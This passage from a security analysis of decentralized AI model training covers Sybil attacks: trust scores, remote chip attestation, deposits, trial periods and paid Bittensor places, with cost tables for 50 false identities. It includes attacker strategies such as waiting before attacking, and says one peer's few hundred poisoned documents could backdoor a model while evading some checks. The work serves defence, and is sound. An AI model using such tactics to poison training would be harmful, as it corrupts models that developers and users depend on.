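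Scores that start from a trusted peer avoid this problem. For example, A can calculate a max-flow score, which measures how much trust can flow from A to each other peer when each rating is treated as a pipe of limited width. No pipe leads from A to the copied group, so C′ scores zero. Loiseau reports that an attacker can't raise its max-flow score by adding identities, although it may still climb the ranking by lowering the scores of others. PathRank, which uses only the best path of trust to each peer, prevents both kinds of manipulation.

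This protection is incomplete for a training run, because influence adds up across identities. If A trusts B at level 5, B can create twenty identities and trust each of them at level 5. None of them scores higher than B, but if each peer's weight in the average were proportional to its score, the twenty together would have 100 units of weight. The operator would have to calculate the flow to all peers together, so that the identities B created shared the five units that reached B.

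Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) found in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman's conditions need strengthening to rule out the most profitable attacks in systems where peers do work for one another. Other designs allow some gain from false identities but limit it by reducing trust with distance from the starting peer, over time, or when it depends on a single path.

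Neither theorem poses the same problem for a trial with random validators. A false identity can't choose who checks it, and honest validators would expose a copied group that had done no work. Templar's ratings also come from measurements of the model, so peers can't vouch for one another.

### Using friendships as evidence

Another family of defences builds the graph from relationships between people. An attacker can create any number of accounts but can persuade only a few honest people to vouch for them, so only a few links connect the false accounts to the rest of the network. The software follows random paths from one known honest member. Few of those paths cross the links, which limits how many false accounts it accepts for each link. The method assumes that honest people form one well-connected group, but real networks split into communities, and an honest community with few outside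 ties looks much like a cluster of false accounts. Attackers can also aim their few links at the community they want to enter. The method is a poor fit for open training runs because their contributors are often strangers to one another.

### The attacker who waits

A good record shows how a peer has behaved so far, and an attacker can earn one with honest work. In Gorbunov and colleagues' main experiments, the malicious peers behaved well for 1,000 steps before they attacked. Waiting for 10,000 steps, when the model was much closer to finished, did not significantly change the result. Attacking only once every ten steps also made no significant difference, except that the disruption was milder and lasted longer.

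The protocol withstood these attacks because validators kept checking peers just as often after they had earned trust. If a run checked peers with long records less often, an attacker could gain by behaving well at first and cheating later. Templar's ratings have a mild form of this weakness, since a peer can keep a good rating for several rounds without a new test.

The trial formula gives a rough limit on the harm a patient attacker can do. A trusted peer sends on average n / (k(1 − δ)) harmful gradients before an honest validator catches it, where n is the number of peers, k the number of validators per step and δ the dishonest share. The trial lasts T times that many steps. An attacker who repeats the trial after every ban can therefore send harmful gradients in at most about 1/(T + 1) of a machine's steps, which is 7% for a T of 13 and under 1% for a T of 130. Sending them less often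 doesn't help the attacker, because each one carries the same risk of detection.

The limit applies only to harm that a check can detect. Gorbunov and colleagues' checks would catch a single poisoned document, but Gauntlet's would probably miss a few hundred. A trial in Covenant-72B, which used Gauntlet, would therefore have delayed a poisoner without exposing them.

Some designs let influence grow with past work. OpenCLAW-Nexus would weight votes by each identity's earlier contributions. Suppose 20 honest machines have been working for 30 days when an attacker joins with 10. After another 30 days, the attacker has done 300 of the 1,500 machine-days and has 20% of the vote. It would have a third if only current work counted. Splitting verified work among more identities doesn't change the attacker's share. But an attacker who joins on the first day gets the full third, and one who stops working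 keeps a vote for a long time. Letting old contributions expire would fix the second problem, but it would also let a late attacker catch up sooner.

Other protocols limit the damage without predicting who will become malicious. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes one that lets honest users work together while capping the harm from each malicious user. Since the cap applies to each user, an attacker with twenty accounts may be able to do up to twenty times the harm, so the operator still needs a way to limit how many accounts each person can hold.

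### Proof from the chip itself

Remote attestation would let a run count graphics chips directly. The manufacturer puts a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When a peer joins, the run sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with a description of its state. The run checks the signature against the certificate and refuses any chip that is already registered, so each card could hold only one identity, however fast it is.

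The run has to keep requesting a signature from each chip throughout training. Otherwise an attacker could rent twenty chips for a few minutes each, register them all, and keep the twenty identities after returning the hardware. A signature shows only that the chip is present, so the run would still need to check the work or require a signed statement about the software to confirm that the chip is training the model.

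In 2025 Nvidia offered this kind of proof on its data-centre chips from the H100 onwards, as part of a mode for processing confidential data. Its GeForce cards for home computers didn't support it. The published entry conditions of Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B, both from 2026, don't include it. Covenant-72B's contributors used large data-centre chips and could probably have supplied it. Requiring it would have excluded the home cards that Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-2 accepted. Contributors who rent their machines would need the cloud company to switch the feature on.

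The proof is also weaker when the contributor owns the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a device fitted between a server's memory and its processor could extract the keys that some Intel processors use to sign similar statements. Until the manufacturer withdrew the certificate, someone with a copied key could claim to have chips that don't exist. The manufacturer becomes the central authority that Douceur's result requires, but it can only vouch for the number of chips, not the number of owners, so a company with 64 genuine chips would get 64 identities.

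## What a large share would cost under each method

Whatever admission method a run uses, an attacker's bill is the number of false identities it needs times the price of each one. For a share s beside n honest identities, that number is again

k = n × s / (1 − s)

In a run with 100 honest identities, an attacker needs 12 identities to hold at least a tenth of the total, 50 to hold a third and 100 to hold half. Each additional percentage point takes more identities than the last, about 1.2 at a share of 10% and four at 50%.

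The prices below are for adding 50 identities to a run with 100 honest ones, a third of the total, for 30 days. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B never had 100 outside contributors at once, so the calculations apply each run's entry conditions to a hypothetical larger group.

### Prices in late 2026

Graphics chips are usually the largest expense. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renters paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon's cloud charged $47.76 an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $5.97 per chip, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026). The rental price of the newer B200 was $9.52 an hour on 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

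Smaller cards are far cheaper. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* gives a typical price of $0.335 an hour on 14 November for the Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation card with the 24 GB of memory that Pluralis requires. That price had more than doubled within a week, so it is only a rough guide. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists much lower prices for the cheapest single offer of each chip, including $0.06 for an RTX 4090 and $3.06 for a B200, but someone who needs 50 machines at once would soon use up such offers.

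Even a buyer with enough money may be unable to fill a very large GPU order. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand capacity for every type of chip had sold out in early 2026, and that the price of one-year H100 contracts had risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March. It is unclear how much the shortage has eased since.

The dollar cost of a place in a subnet depends on the price of TAO, Bittensor's currency. TAO was priced at $264.83 on 7 September (Bevah, *Top Reasons Why Bittensor (TAO) Price is Surging Today*, 2026) and at about $232 on 2 November, according to a promotional release (TokenWire, *Bittensor Price Prediction*, 2026). Fifty TAO cost $15,000 at April's price of roughly $300 and $11,600 in November, although the entry rules had not changed.

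### Approval by the operator

No market sells an operator's approval. An attacker either brings real machines under several names or deceives the people who decide.

On INTELLECT-1's rental route, Prime Intellect required eight H100s for each contribution. Fifty contributions would take 400 chips, which cost $1,096 an hour at the transaction price. That is about $789,000 for 30 days, or $1.7 million at Amazon's price. Nous Research asked early Psyche contributors for 64 H100s each, so 50 genuine contributions would take 3,200 chips and cost $6.3 million for 30 days at the transaction price.

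An attacker who deceives the reviewers may need far less hardware. If reviewers catch nine in ten false applications, the attacker needs about 500 applications to get 50 accepted, five times the number of honest participants. Invented companies with websites and references might be accepted more often, but nobody has published what it costs to fool an AI training operator this way.

### Accounts, deposits and trial work

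Under Pluralis' limits, 50 peers need 25 accounts at two peers each or 10 at five. The accounts are free, and a phone check at Japanese prices would add at most $125. If every peer has to do its share of the work, 50 cards at $0.335 an hour cost about $12,100 for 30 days. Pluralis also accepts spot instances, rented machines that usually cost less but that the provider can take back at any time.

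Putting several peers on one large card would save no money at these prices. The 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q typically rents for $1.38 an hour, and four 24 GB cards rent for a total of $1.34.

An attacker with 50 identities in INTELLECT-2 would have needed 10,000 tokens, which Prime Intellect gave out for free, so the task would have been to get through onboarding and onto the whitelist 50 times. Doing honest work under all 50 identities would cost about $48,000, assuming each used four consumer cards, the minimum the company named, and those cards rent for as much as the workstation card.

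If contributors pay the deposit themselves, an attacker who is never caught loses only the interest on that money. At the $37.80 deposit calculated earlier to deter lazy work, 50 identities require $1,890, which costs $16 in interest over 30 days at 10% a year. At the $987.80 deposit meant to deter sabotage, they require $49,390, which costs $406 in interest.

Some proposals treat the deposit as if the attacker had spent it. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) pays each identity a fixed base reward, plus a reward for the new information its update adds. An attacker who splits an update among n identities earns the same total information reward but collects n base rewards. The paper subtracts n deposits and n attestation costs (the cost of certifying each identity) and concludes that splitting is never profitable if the deposit is at least as large as the base reward.

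If the base reward and the deposit are both $5 per identity, an attacker with 50 identities collects $250 in base rewards and locks up $250 in deposits. If the run returns the deposits after 30 days, the attacker loses only about $2 in interest. After subtracting the $5 a single honest identity would have earned, the attacker is $243 ahead before paying for attestation. Each attestation would have to cost nearly $5 to remove the profit. An operator could also drop the base reward, the only part of the payment that grows with the number of identities.

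With trial work, most of an attacker's cost comes after admission. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a trial lasting 1% of the run, or about seven hours in 30 days. Their rules let a run with 100 trusted peers test 50 newcomers at once, so an attacker could bring in all 50 identities together if no honest newcomers were waiting. The cards would cost about $120 for those seven hours. But every identity must keep producing checked work until the run ends, which raises the total to the same $12,100 as in a Pluralis-style run with checks.

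### Paid places

The price of 50 places on Bittensor depends mostly on how quickly the buyer takes them and how popular the subnet is. If the fee starts at 1 TAO, taking one place every 24 minutes costs 50 TAO ($11,600) and takes 20 hours. Buying all 50 in one rush costs 3,387 TAO ($786,000). In an idle subnet, where the fee is at its minimum of 0.0005 TAO, the same 50 places cost $5.80 at the slower pace and about 201 TAO ($46,600) in a rush. The fee in Templar's subnet changes with demand, so the comparison below assumes a starting fee of 1 TAO and one purchase every 24 minutes.

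Besides the nonrefundable fee, the attacker needs hardware good enough to rank well. At eight B200s per identity, the hardware expected for Covenant-72B, 50 identities need 400 chips, which cost $2.74 million to rent for 30 days. At GPUTable's lowest price, the rent would be $881,000, if 400 chips were available at that price.

Locking part of the entry fee until a peer earns it back doesn't make an attack more expensive if the total fee stays the same, because the most an attacker can lose is still the whole fee. In Bittensor's own example, a dishonest trader pays 10 TAO to enter and collects 80 TAO with a strategy that is bound to fail eventually, for a profit of 70. The owner responds by locking nine of the ten and releasing one for every five earned. Bittensor calculates that, to break even, the trader must now earn about 8.3 TAO before validators stop paying. But a trader who still collects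 80 recovers all nine and makes a profit of 79.

The lock can also let the owner charge a much higher total price without driving off honest peers, since they eventually recover most of what they pay. At 100 TAO with 90% locked, an honest peer loses the same 10 TAO as before, while an attacker whom validators catch immediately loses all 100. Both need the full 100 TAO up front.

Bittensor also describes a marketplace for rented machines where validators verify how many machines each peer has and stop paying any peer that hasn't locked 25 of the subnet's tokens per machine. Registering four machines under four keys therefore requires the same total deposit as registering them under one.

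### The methods compared

In the table, D marks a documented condition or price, C a figure calculated from documented values, and A a figure that depends on an assumption. All totals are for 50 identities over 30 days.

| Method and model | One more identity | Does the cost recur? | 50, if someone checks the work | 50, if nobody does | What stops the attempt first | Honest contributors shut out |
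|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval with rented servers (INTELLECT-1) | 8 H100s (D), $526 a day (C) | Daily | $789,000 (C) | $789,000 (C) | Finding 400 chips, or the operator noticing | Anyone with their own or a smaller server |
| Approval after screening (Psyche) | 64 H100s (D), $4,209 a day (C), and an application | Chips daily, application once | $6.3 million (C) | Unknown | The reviewers | Anyone with fewer than 64 H100s |
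| Free accounts with a cap (Pluralis-8B) | One 24 GB card (D), $8 a day (C), and an account for every 2 or 5 peers (D) | Card daily, account once | $12,100 (C) | $0 to $125 (A) | A shortage of places | People outside North America or with smaller cards |
| Free deposit (INTELLECT-2) | 4 consumer cards (D), $32 a day (A), and 200 free tokens (D) | Cards daily | $48,000 (A) | $0 (C) | The whitelist | People not on the whitelist |
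| Paid deposit | One 24 GB card, $8 a day, and $37.80 locked (A) | Card daily, deposit returned | $12,100, with $1,890 locked (A) | $16, with $1,890 locked (A) | A failed check | People without savings |
| Paid places with a ranking (Covenant-72B) | 8 B200s (D), $1,828 a day (C), and a fee of $232 (A) | Chips daily, fee again after each removal | $2.74 million (C) and $11,600 in fees (A) | $11,600 (A) | The ranking | Anyone without 8 B200s |
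| Trial work | One 24 GB card, $8 a day (A) | Daily | $12,100 (A) | $0 (A) | The limit on newcomers | People whose machines often disconnect |

Among runs that check the work, total costs differ mainly because the runs required machines of different sizes. If every method required one 24 GB card per identity, the cards would cost $12,100 under each. Paid places would nearly double that total. A paid deposit would add $16, account caps would add up to $125, and a trial would add nothing. Screening would add the cost of successfully deceiving the screeners 50 times, which is unknown.

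When nobody checks the work, an attacker no longer needs a machine for each identity, and the ranking of methods by cost changes. INTELLECT-1's rental route becomes the most expensive one with a known price, because the operator's platform supplies a real server with every place, though the attacker could recover part of the rent by using the chips for something else. The cost of paid places falls from $2.75 million to $11,600, because training accounted for more than 99% of the earlier figure. The costs of the deposit, account and trial methods drop to almost nothing.

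The figures that assume no checking are more realistic for some of these runs. Neither INTELLECT-1 nor Psyche had a working check on the quality of training. Pluralis lists defence against hostile peers as future work, but its peers lose traffic if they answer too slowly, so an attacker would still need some machines with fast connections. The higher figure fits Covenant-72B better, because that run measured what each update did to the model.

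### Fewer honest peers make an attack cheaper

The formula multiplies the price of an identity by the number of honest identities, so an admission condition that doubles the price but drives away half the honest contributors leaves the attacker's cost unchanged.

In INTELLECT-1, an attacker would have needed seven servers, costing $3,700 a day at current prices, to make up a third of the average alongside 13 honest peers. In Covenant-72B, a third of the average was seven of its twenty slots, and machines good enough to win them would cost $12,800 a day. The middle stages of Pluralis-8B had about 80 peers, 20 of them run by Pluralis. There, 27 places would have given an attacker a third of the weight for $217 a day, using 14 accounts with up to two peers each or six with up to five.

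Covenant-72B's hardware requirement made each false identity about 227 times as expensive as in Pluralis-8B. The whole attack would have cost only 59 times as much, because so few honest peers could meet the requirement.

### What the attacker would get

An attacker who puts a real machine behind every identity to earn money has no advantage over an honest contributor of the same size. In a Covenant-like run with 100 honest peers and 50 false ones, all earning the same, the attacker receives a third of the rewards. It covers its costs if the run pays out about $275,000 a day in total, and the honest peers cover theirs at the same total.

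If the run doesn't check work, the attacker spends only the $11,600 in fees and still receives a third of the rewards, so it profits once the run pays more than about $1,200 a day. The reward pool can also change during a run. According to Bittensor's *Running a subnet*, an owner may adjust the peers' share of new tokens once a week, from the default of 41% down to a minimum of 33%.

Between these extremes, an attacker's share depends on the payment rule. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) compares a system that measures the quality of each update with a privacy-preserving one that reveals only that an update has passed a quality threshold. In the private system, K false identities that barely pass take K/(n + K) of the pool alongside n honest peers, the same share as K excellent ones. Fifty false identities alongside 100 honest peers would take a third. If pay followed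 quality and the false updates were half as good as the honest ones, they would take a fifth. The paper proves that the private system always gives the attacker more when honest updates are better than false ones, so hiding the scores weakens Sybil resistance.

Under Pluralis Research's *Points & Leaderboard*, points carry no financial reward. A peer is credited with one petaFLOP, or 10¹⁵ operations, for each hour it is present, however fast its card is. A card that does 80 trillion operations a second can do that much work in about 12 seconds, so fifty idle peers would earn in an hour roughly what one such card earns in ten minutes of work. They would be worth running only for someone who expects the points to become money and can get the places in the run almost free.

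Influence over the model has no market price, but an attacker may not need a third of the run to plant a backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and one peer that trains on its own copy of the text could supply them. The attacker would then need only one identity, which costs about $16,000 for 30 days under INTELLECT-1's conditions or $55,000 under Covenant-72B's. Making additional identities more expensive would not deter that attacker. Pluralis-8B was cheaper to enter, but contributors could not choose the training text.

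### Documented cases

None of the operators' reports on the runs in the table describes one party caught posing as many contributors. That is weak evidence that it never happened, because the reports' counts can include the same person more than once. Lidin and colleagues count numbered places on the blockchain, and Avraham and colleagues count operators, many of whom they don't know. Accusations may also have appeared in the projects' chat channels but not in published reports.

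The closest sign of one owner holding several places comes from Covenant-72B, where the validator filtered out updates suspected of being copies. Copying is the obvious way to fill several places with one machine, but it is just as useful to someone with one place who wants to avoid the work. The Covenant-72B report doesn't say how many suspected copies were rejected or whether any of the keys behind them had the same owner.

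Abuse is better documented in networks that don't train models. Qazi describes faked locations and self-purchased services in Helium and Filecoin, where participants could earn tokens and sell them. INTELLECT-2 handed out free tokens and Pluralis-8B gave points, so the Templar runs are the only ones in the table where false identities had an obvious cash return.
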